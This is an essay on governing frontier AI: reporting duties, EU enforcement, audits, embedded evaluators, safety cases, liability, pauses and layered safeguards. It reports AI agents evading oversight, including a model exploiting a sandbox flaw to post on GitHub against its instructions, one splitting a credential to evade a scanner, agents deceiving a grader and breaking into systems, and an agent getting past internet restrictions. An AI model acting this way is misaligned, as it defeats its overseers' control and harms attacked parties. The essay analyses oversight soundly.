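| Incident reporting | What went wrong, and how | After the event, once the developer has noticed it |
| Information requests | Documents and test results the developer already has | Whenever the regulator sends one |
| Audits | Whether the developer's claims match its evidence | Usually after the developer has written its own account |
| Embedded evaluators | How a model behaves in training and internal use | While the model is still in development |
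| Safety cases | The developer's reasons for thinking a step is safe | Before the developer takes the step |
| Liability with insurance | What an insurer thinks the risk will cost | Before any harm if insurers set conditions, otherwise after it |

### Reports of incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. In the European Union, developers of the largest models must report incidents at once, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

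A deadline like New York's would have shortened some of the reporting delays of 2026, such as the ten days or more that OpenAI took to tell Australia that an agent had broken into the country's Medicare portal. But the deadlines in California and New York start only when the developer learns of an incident, and Anthropic's records had contained evidence of break-ins by its models for up to three months before anyone searched them. Reporting rules therefore achieve little unless developers must also monitor for incidents, since a developer that never searches has nothing to report.

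The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would qualify.

Internal use of models is another gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). It applies to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. The most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release, so regulators most need to hear about internal use.

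### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

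Developers of models that may pose *systemic risk* (large-scale risk) must run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, document serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that publishing such a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer. Models on sale before August 2025 have a transition period.

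The Commission first used its powers within weeks, when its AI Office sent formal requests for information. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, and cash.ch reports that its recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

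A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It is building secure test environments for these evaluations, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On 11 September a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

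These are the strongest powers any government has for learning about frontier models, but using them takes time. The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, six or seven weeks after it sent the requests, and a leading model usually keeps its lead for about that long. The requests can bring out unpublished information that a company holds, which may be a lot, but not the results of tests it has never run. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models, who may know about problems that a developer leaves out of its reply.

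### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside review can show that a developer's argument is weak even when its conclusion is right. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

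METR said that with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the non-public material the reviewers had access to, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so the audit could still improve the argument. But METR published its review on 8 May, about three months after the model's release, too late to improve the original decision.

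Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for outside testing to start well before a model is finished. It points out that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened earlier in development. Such tests also don't show whether a company monitors all its internal systems or responds well to warnings. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee, and can examine training as it happens.

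In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used this access to assess the risk from AI agents inside the companies. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, pledged to embed evaluators at their companies. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so no one can take a company to court for breaking it.

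The two companies have carried out their pledges differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced 15 October 2026 | Agreements signed 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like access for a METR team | Selected models, data, code, records and staff, depending on the task |
| Publication | METR will publish its risk assessments | Apollo will publish two reports, and Goodfire some of its findings |

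The Anthropic column comes from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and the OpenAI column from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

Apollo's work at OpenAI shows what embedded evaluators could find out. A team of six will spend four months testing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward this behavior, that strong tests do not elicit it, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An evaluator who tested only the released model could hardly examine the first and third claims.

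OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. These terms are better than an ordinary confidentiality agreement because readers will be able to see where evidence is missing, though they won't learn what it was.

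Evaluators also need independence. Anthropic says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, would address part of this problem by having AI auditors register with the state and letting people report auditors' misconduct.

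Staff must also feel free to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, and evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less from frightened staff.

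### A safety case for a training run

A safety case shifts the work of arguing that a system is safe to its developer. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to the development of AI models as well as their release. OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026 would require safety documentation during development, as a condition for continuing a large training run.

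Anyone writing a safety case would first have to define the system. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the parts they are responsible for, then state the conditions in which the system will operate. Long doubts that these methods work for advanced AI, because applying them immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. The Hugging Face attack illustrates one difficulty. An engineer can say what traffic a bridge will carry, but OpenAI's agents left the conditions their testers had planned for.

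The main claim would be that continuing the training run creates an acceptably small risk of serious harm. OpenAI's guidelines suggest four supporting claims, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

| Claim | Evidence the guidelines call for | What nobody can yet supply |
|---|---|---|
| Training will not teach the model to cheat or subvert its controls | Reviews of training data, penalties for exploiting tests, blocking thresholds for evaluation awareness | The rate at which auditors miss a hidden aim |
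| If the model tries to escape, it will fail | Attacks on the test environment by versions of the model saved during training | Results for the stronger model that will exist later in the run |
| If it escapes, staff will notice and stop it | Live monitoring, records that agents cannot alter, automatic pauses | Assurance that the model's written reasoning will reveal its plan |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Written dissents, a list of remaining risks, approval by senior leaders | A complete list of the ways the run could go wrong |

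The claim about escape is the easiest to support, because testers can attack the barriers and count the successes. If 59 independent and realistic attempts all failed, they could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one in 20 such attempts would succeed. The result would hold only for a model as strong as the one tested, so developers would have to repeat the attacks as the model improved, and set a point at which the training run stops if they have not repeated them.

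Safeguards may also fail together. Suppose a training run has a one in ten chance of producing a model that tries to escape, such a model has a one in 20 chance of getting out, and monitors miss one escape in ten. If these chances are independent, one run in 2,000 leads to an unnoticed escape. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If monitors miss half of the models that get out, the figure rises to one in 400. No one has measured how closely such failures are linked in frontier models.

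A safety case written today would therefore rest mainly on containment. In November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that it relies heavily on sandboxing during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment" to prevent harm. Containment is a reasonable basis for a training run without internet access but a poor one for release, when the developer deliberately gives the model access to people's computers and the case depends much more on the claim about the model's aims. The September guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, although OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves to either stage.

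Mowshowitz doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would help with the measurement problem because attempts are more common than successes, so researchers would have more data. He would also let the board and technical staff veto a run, as well as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. But all of these people would work for or oversee the same company, while in the industries OpenAI cites as models, someone outside the company usually judges the safety case.

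### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for damage that its model does to others. If the developer must also carry insurance, an insurer has to estimate the risk beforehand. Suppose the insurer covers a loss of $1 billion and puts the chance of that loss at 2 percent a year. It must charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If the developer can show that better monitoring cuts the chance to 0.5 percent, the break-even premium falls to $5 million, so the evidence is worth up to $15 million a year to the developer.

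Liability gives a developer less incentive to produce evidence about risks when the possible loss exceeds what it could pay. If a model could cause $1 trillion in damage and its developer could pay at most $50 billion, the developer would bear only a twentieth of the loss. An insurer would also have no past claims from which to estimate the probability of such a loss. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addresses a similar problem in American nuclear power. It requires operators to carry insurance but caps their liability, which leaves part of the risk with the public.

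Lawsuits can bring out evidence, though usually only after harm has occurred, and the threat of one may discourage a company from writing down its doubts. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let a developer whose model was certified by an approved private body use the certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. This would have rewarded developers for submitting to inspection, but a careless certifier would have removed the pressure of liability without producing useful evidence.

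In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Mowshowitz is unsure whether the case has merit. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

### Decisions that evidence has changed

Developers have changed course mostly in response to evidence they gathered themselves. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Earlier in 2026 it paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. The model's instructions allowed it to post results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and published them on GitHub. In another case it split up an access credential to evade a security scanner. Existing tests had not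 caught such behaviour, so OpenAI built new ones from these failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access.

No release decision described here resulted from a legal disclosure duty. The clearest effects of these duties so far are documents, such as OpenAI's governance framework. The government's order against Claude Fable 5 followed research by Amazon rather than a report that Anthropic had to file. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was also voluntary, and it was expected to lead to a better document.

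That record is disappointing but short, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the Commission's powers for about four months. A fair test would look for cases where a regulator's question or a mandatory report led a developer to delay, change or withdraw a planned model. If there were still none after two or three years of enforcement, the duties would probably be producing paperwork without changing what developers release.

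### When no method can measure the risk

The main objection to all these tools is that a law can't create a scientific method for producing the evidence it requires. OpenAI itself writes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". If no method can show that a model has no hidden aims, auditors can't show it even with full access, and a safety case, though more formal, will have the same gap as a system card.

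A legal duty can still determine who has to wait. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and the evidence about them is as follows.

| | Evidence shows danger | Evidence is inconclusive | Evidence indicates safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous models | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 90 harmless models | 2 | 30 | 58 |

If the government must prove danger before it can stop a release, developers release 95 models, seven of them dangerous. If developers must instead show safety, using the same tests, they release 59, one of them dangerous. The stricter rule keeps six more dangerous models off the market and delays 30 harmless ones. As in the choice between full and limited use, whether the stricter rule is better depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do.

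The stricter rule also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. If such tests cleared 20 of the 30 harmless models, only ten would still be waiting. Both rules let through the dangerous model with reassuring evidence, which could be one that detects when it is being tested.

In August 2026, OpenAI applied this rule to itself by keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it sought "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It resumed the run on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Nobody outside OpenAI decided whether the new evidence was enough.

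A burden of proof that no developer can meet amounts to a ban. Lawmakers who want something less strict have to set a standard that a careful developer could meet, such as containment that survives a stated number of attacks, and raise it as methods improve. They would also have to admit that a model that passes may still be dangerous in ways the standard does not cover.

The standard must apply to competitors as well. In September OpenAI wanted international technical standards that explicitly ruled out licensing, mandatory pre-release testing or approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). By the start of December OpenAI was proposing that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. OpenAI said it had paused its own training at a commercial cost, without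 knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

The December proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A company could therefore be the only one able to tell whether its model had reached the threshold at which it must provide evidence.

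## Keeping AI correctable and limiting harm

Some strategies could limit the harm from AI even if nobody ever finds a way to measure the danger. Society can keep its uses of AI easy to reverse, following Collingridge's advice to make reversible decisions. Developers can slow down, as AI companies did in 2026 when they paused parts of their work. Both can add layers of safeguards, like those in nuclear power and aviation, so that a single failure does limited damage.

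### Decisions that people can reverse

Collingridge thought governments should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling trace this advice to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who preferred small changes that the affected groups keep adjusting. A small step does little damage if it goes wrong, and many small steps can still add up to a large change. When nobody knows what a correction would cost, Collingridge advised choosing an option with low fixed costs, because people lose less money if they abandon it.

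This approach suits AI because it also covers harms that nobody has thought of. Suppose a hospital tries an AI system on one ward, keeps its old software running and has its staff practise working without AI. The hospital doesn't need to know in advance whether the system will invent test results or give some patients worse advice than others, because it can go back to its old way of working in either case.

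AI companies and their customers have adopted parts of this approach. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected partners and gave the public a more restricted version, Fable 5, which passes blocked requests to an older model. The Pentagon now has several AI suppliers.

Staged access can reduce a developer's lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the personal blog Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. But each stage tests only the version its users have. Anthropic's partners used a version with fewer safeguards, so their experience could reveal little about the public version's safeguards, which Amazon got around within days.

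Small stages also miss rare faults. Suppose a model causes serious harm once in a million uses, and 10,000 early users each use it ten times. The chance that any of them encounters the fault is about 10 percent. After general release, ten million uses would probably produce about ten cases. Staged access therefore works well for common faults, but it works for rare ones only if society can tolerate the first few cases.

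Keeping people who can work without AI is harder, because it raises a company's costs above its competitors'. In the earlier example of an insurance office, 80 staff with the newest model could process 1,000 claims a week, which would take 100 staff without AI. An office that kept all 100 would spend 25 percent more on wages than a rival that cut to 80. Keeping 90 would cost 12.5 percent more and allow the office to process 900 claims a week if it lost AI altogether. Few companies will pay for this unless their competitors must do the same.

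A regulator could require only essential services, such as hospitals, payments and electricity, to be able to complete a minimum share of their normal work without their main AI supplier, and a lower share without any AI. Governments could also stop encouraging dependence. Genus and Stirling conclude from Collingridge's work that states should not use subsidies or tax allowances to favour particular technologies, which would count against paying companies to adopt AI before they can go back to working without it.

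Collingridge also thought that trial and error works only if groups with different interests share power and each has a veto. In a hospital, this might mean letting nurses or patients' representatives stop a trial. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected. Giving every group a veto would also slow down useful applications, though a delay on one ward is far less disruptive than withdrawing a system from a whole health service.

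The main weakness of reversible decisions is that they only work if someone notices the harm in time. The approach suits biased hiring software or unreliable medical summaries. It does little against a model that helps someone start a pandemic, and nobody can recall model weights once a developer has published them. Reversal also fails if the fallback, whether an older model or a second supplier's, has the same fault.

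Developing a frontier model is hard to divide into small steps because a company commits a large amount of computing power to a single training run. But the company can stop at fixed points during the run and continue only if the results are acceptable. This makes the decision to train a model easier to correct, if the company is willing to lose time.

### The pauses of 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a policy of pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped this commitment and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI still stopped some of their work later that year.

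| Month | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident that it had additional safeguards |
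| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

Axios reported OpenAI's two-week pause, and Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in training got past internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites. These were large interruptions for companies that compete on speed, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as costly.

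Anthropic's November decision was different because no incident prompted it, according to Amodei. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company raised the safety and security standards it requires before training the next generation. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters to make model weights harder to steal and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

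Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

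The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The blog also says that the company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, told investors about a delay of more than a month. If so, Anthropic really did postpone something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it decided to do so at least a month before Amodei's essay. Meanwhile, it released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

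*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, eleven days after they began trading. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7 percent but notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the delay may not explain it. The rise is weak evidence that pauses cost AI companies little.

In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but in November it delayed training without waiting for competitors to do the same. This was more cautious than its policy required. But a company can end a voluntary delay as easily as it started one, and pressure to end one may grow now that Anthropic has shareholders to satisfy.

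### The argument for a slower pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents with the same aims could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

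Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He does not want companies to stop training models. Companies cannot simply agree on a common pace, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when people were already calling for one, because the models of the time were too weak. They could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a serious way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He believes current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

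A delay must be long enough to produce the knowledge a government needs. In the earlier calculation, researchers gained 10 units of knowledge a month, a government needed 60 units to act, and half the knowledge expired with each new generation of models, so knowledge never rose above 40. A single six-week delay would raise it to 55, still too little. It would reach 60 if research also went a third faster during the delay, perhaps because companies had moved staff to safety work. But knowledge would fall to 30 when the next generation arrived.

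A permanently slower pace does more than a single pause. If each generation lasted three and a half months instead of two, knowledge would approach 70 units before each release, and a government would have enough knowledge during a few weeks of each cycle. This supports Amodei's preference for pacing, but only if the whole industry slows down. If one company delays, its competitors keep releasing models that researchers have not studied.

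In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes a law to limit the pace of frontier AI development and the use of AI to build its own successors. According to Tech Trenches, he wants every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If a generation takes four months to develop, this wait would lengthen the time between generations by 50 to 75 percent, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait would lengthen it by about 12 percent. These are upper limits, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

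Anthropic exempts research on alignment and security from its 14-day rule, which is sensible because the rule is meant to give this work more time. But exempt research is hard to separate from other research, since better training methods may make a model both more reliable and more capable, and the company itself decides which research is exempt. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records could check individual decisions, but only if the rule defined the two kinds of research in advance.

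### The case for an international halt

An international halt would go further by stopping every country from developing more capable models until certain conditions were met. It is the only one of these strategies that would protect people from a system that defeats every safeguard and causes sudden, permanent harm. It would also remove the worry that a cautious company would lose its lead to a careless one. Governments would not have to predict which new abilities will be dangerous, because the new models would not exist.

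*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes past pauses in dangerous research, including early recombinant DNA work and, decades later, American-funded experiments that made influenza viruses more transmissible. Parson thinks such controls worked partly because the researchers formed small, well-connected groups that could debate the danger calmly. Privately funded scientists also tended to follow the public agencies. Similarly few companies build frontier models, but they pay for their own work. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

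Amodei opposes a halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology promises great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the first reason applies only to a halt that leaves out other countries. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. If Amodei thinks it would, they disagree mostly about diplomacy; if not, they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much good it will do.

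Rivalry is still a serious obstacle to anything less than a universal halt. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If American companies delayed by six weeks while Chinese companies carried on, that lead would shrink to about 4.5 to 10.5 months, and four such delays could use up a six-month lead. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if the question is whether Chinese developers would push the frontier much further by themselves.

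A halt would also be hard to verify. The largest training runs need data centres that are difficult to hide, so inspectors could probably detect a violation on that scale. But developers can also improve a finished model with better scaffolding, longer reasoning and further training. A halt on large training runs alone would not stop these improvements, and extending it to research on methods would require governments to monitor work that leaves much less physical evidence.

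The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This could help them respond to an accident, but inspecting each other's data centres would require far more trust. For now, a slowdown among American companies seems more achievable than a global halt, although it offers less protection.

Even a perfectly verified halt raises the question of when it should end. Researchers could go on studying existing models, but they might learn little about systems that nobody had built. Amodei's comparison with bacteria could then apply to today's models too. If the parties agreed to resume only when they had strong evidence of safety, and no method could produce that evidence, the halt would become permanent. A permanent halt might be the right decision if the danger is large enough, but governments should admit that they are choosing one.

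Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out. Such a promise protects people only from dangers that the company discovers in time, so the information problem remains.

### Layers of safeguards

Nuclear power shows how safeguards can work without a complete understanding of the danger. Engineers expect parts to fail, so they use backup systems, strict procedures and training to keep small failures from becoming disasters. When reactors failed at Fukushima in 2011, the last safeguard, evacuation, largely worked. According to Parson, the public received so little radiation that the projected number of deaths from it rounds to zero, although the evacuation caused about fifty deaths among ill and elderly people.

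Suppose an AI developer trains a model to refuse dangerous actions, monitors what it does, and runs it in a sealed environment. If each of these three barriers stops 90 percent of failures and they work independently, one failure in 1,000 gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a single fault disables all three barriers, for example because the model has learned to recognise when its developers are checking it. The share of failures that get through becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent, which is some 50 times as high as before.

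| Design | Share of failures that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three barriers with a 5% chance of a common fault | about 1 in 20 |
| A fourth barrier with the same common fault | about 1 in 20 |
| Three barriers, with the chance of a common fault cut to 1% | about 1 in 90 |
| Three barriers with a 5% chance of a common fault, and a fourth that doesn't share it | about 1 in 200 |

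A fourth safeguard makes a system about ten times safer if it fails for different reasons than the first three, but adds almost nothing if it is of the same kind. Fukushima, for example, had several sources of electricity, but the earthquake cut off the outside supply and the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. A developer should therefore spend less on adding similar safeguards and more on finding out what its existing ones have in common.

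Safeguards may be more likely to share the same faults in AI because developers use AI to build and run them. Anthropic, for instance, is replacing outside software with its own, and Claude is helping to write it. This protects the company from flaws others introduced. But if Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, it may leave that flaw in the software meant to contain its successors, and a monitor based on Claude may overlook it too. Using another company's model as the monitor would help, unless both models learned the same weakness from similar training data.

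### Where the comparison with nuclear power fails

Unlike a valve in a reactor, an AI agent may look for ways around the next safeguard. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this when they worked out how a grader might judge them and tried to deceive it. Even if an agent's attempts were independent, a barrier that stops 90 percent of them would have only about a 35 percent chance of stopping all of ten. An agent can try thousands of times, remember what worked and share it with others, so its attempts are not independent.

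Aviation and nuclear power also became safer as their designs settled and operators gathered experience. Parson describes how aviation meticulously tracks lesser failures, which gives engineers evidence about serious ones before they happen. AI companies are less open. According to KTVU, Google revealed in September, and only after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Even with better reporting, engineers would have to apply the lessons to models that change within months.

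Nuclear plants are few, and competent organisations run them. Frontier AI developers are also few and competent, but anyone can run a model with public weights and remove its safeguards. Even in nuclear power, Parson considers the diversion of material for weapons one of the most serious unresolved risks, because the precautions against it are less strict than those inside a plant. Stolen model weights would create a similar problem, and Anthropic's restricted clusters are a safeguard against theft.

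Barriers outside the companies are therefore important. If a power company fixes a flaw in its network, the repair protects it from criminals, hostile states and AI agents. Amodei considers the 18,000 issues that Anthropic fixed typical of what AI is finding across the industry, so the abilities that make attacks easier can also help defenders. The result depends on whether defenders repair the flaws before attackers use them. Large technology companies can do this quickly, while a small hospital may take months to install an update.

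Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this kind of resilience, which is their best answer to models that nobody can recall. It is weaker in biology, because defenders cannot repair people's immune systems as they would software. Protections such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring for new diseases have to be in place before an outbreak begins.

Parson admits that nuclear safety may be too cautious, with some controls that cost a lot and achieve little. The industry accepted this because the public feared a disaster and no one seriously opposed strict rules. AI companies have no such agreement among themselves or with governments. Anyone who proposes an expensive safeguard against an uncertain danger will have to explain why competitors should pay for it as well.

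### What each strategy costs and saves

The earlier example of full and limited use can help compare the strategies. As before, benign AI earns 20 units over two periods, and harmful AI causes a loss of 100. Harm can now be gradual, with half the loss in each period, or sudden. Suppose that keeping AI correctable costs 2 units and lets a government withdraw it after the first period. Suppose also that layers of safeguards cost another 2 units and stop 95 percent of sudden harm but no gradual harm. The figures for harmful AI leave out any benefits.

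| Strategy | AI is benign | Harm is gradual | Harm is sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 20 | −100 | −100 |
| Correctable use | 18 | −52 | −102 |
| Layers of safeguards | 18 | −102 | −7 |
| Both | 16 | −54 | −9 |
| Pause for one period, and the truth emerges | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause for one period, and nobody learns anything | 10 | −50 | −100 |

If AI is benign, the pause gives up by far the most benefit. Patients have to wait longer for new treatments, for example, and Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Correctable use and safeguards give up much less, but each protects against only one kind of harm.

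Suppose the chance of harm is 10 percent, split equally between the two kinds. The expected value is 8 units with no precaution, 8.5 with correctable use, about 10.8 with safeguards, and about 11.3 with both. A pause has an expected value of 9 if the truth is certain to emerge and 1.5 if nothing is learned. If learning is certain, a pause becomes the best choice once the chance of harm exceeds 16 percent. A pause with only a 50 percent chance of learning is never better than combining correctable use and safeguards.

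A pause can also buy time to build the other protections. If a delay of a tenth of a period lost 1 unit of value and allowed developers to have both protections ready, the expected value would be about 10.4 units, well above the 8 units for going ahead without them. Anthropic's delay appears to have this purpose, since the company is using the time to improve its security and monitoring. A short delay can be justified without discovering whether AI is dangerous, as long as the safeguards are better at the end of it.

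The example favors safeguards by assuming that they stop 95 percent of sudden harm. If a capable model could defeat them half the time, the two protections together would have an expected value of about 9, barely more than doing nothing. A pause that was certain to produce learning would then be about as good, and a long halt would be easier to defend. The choice between building safeguards and stopping development therefore depends heavily on how well safeguards hold against the most capable models, which developers could begin to measure by having those models attack the safeguards.
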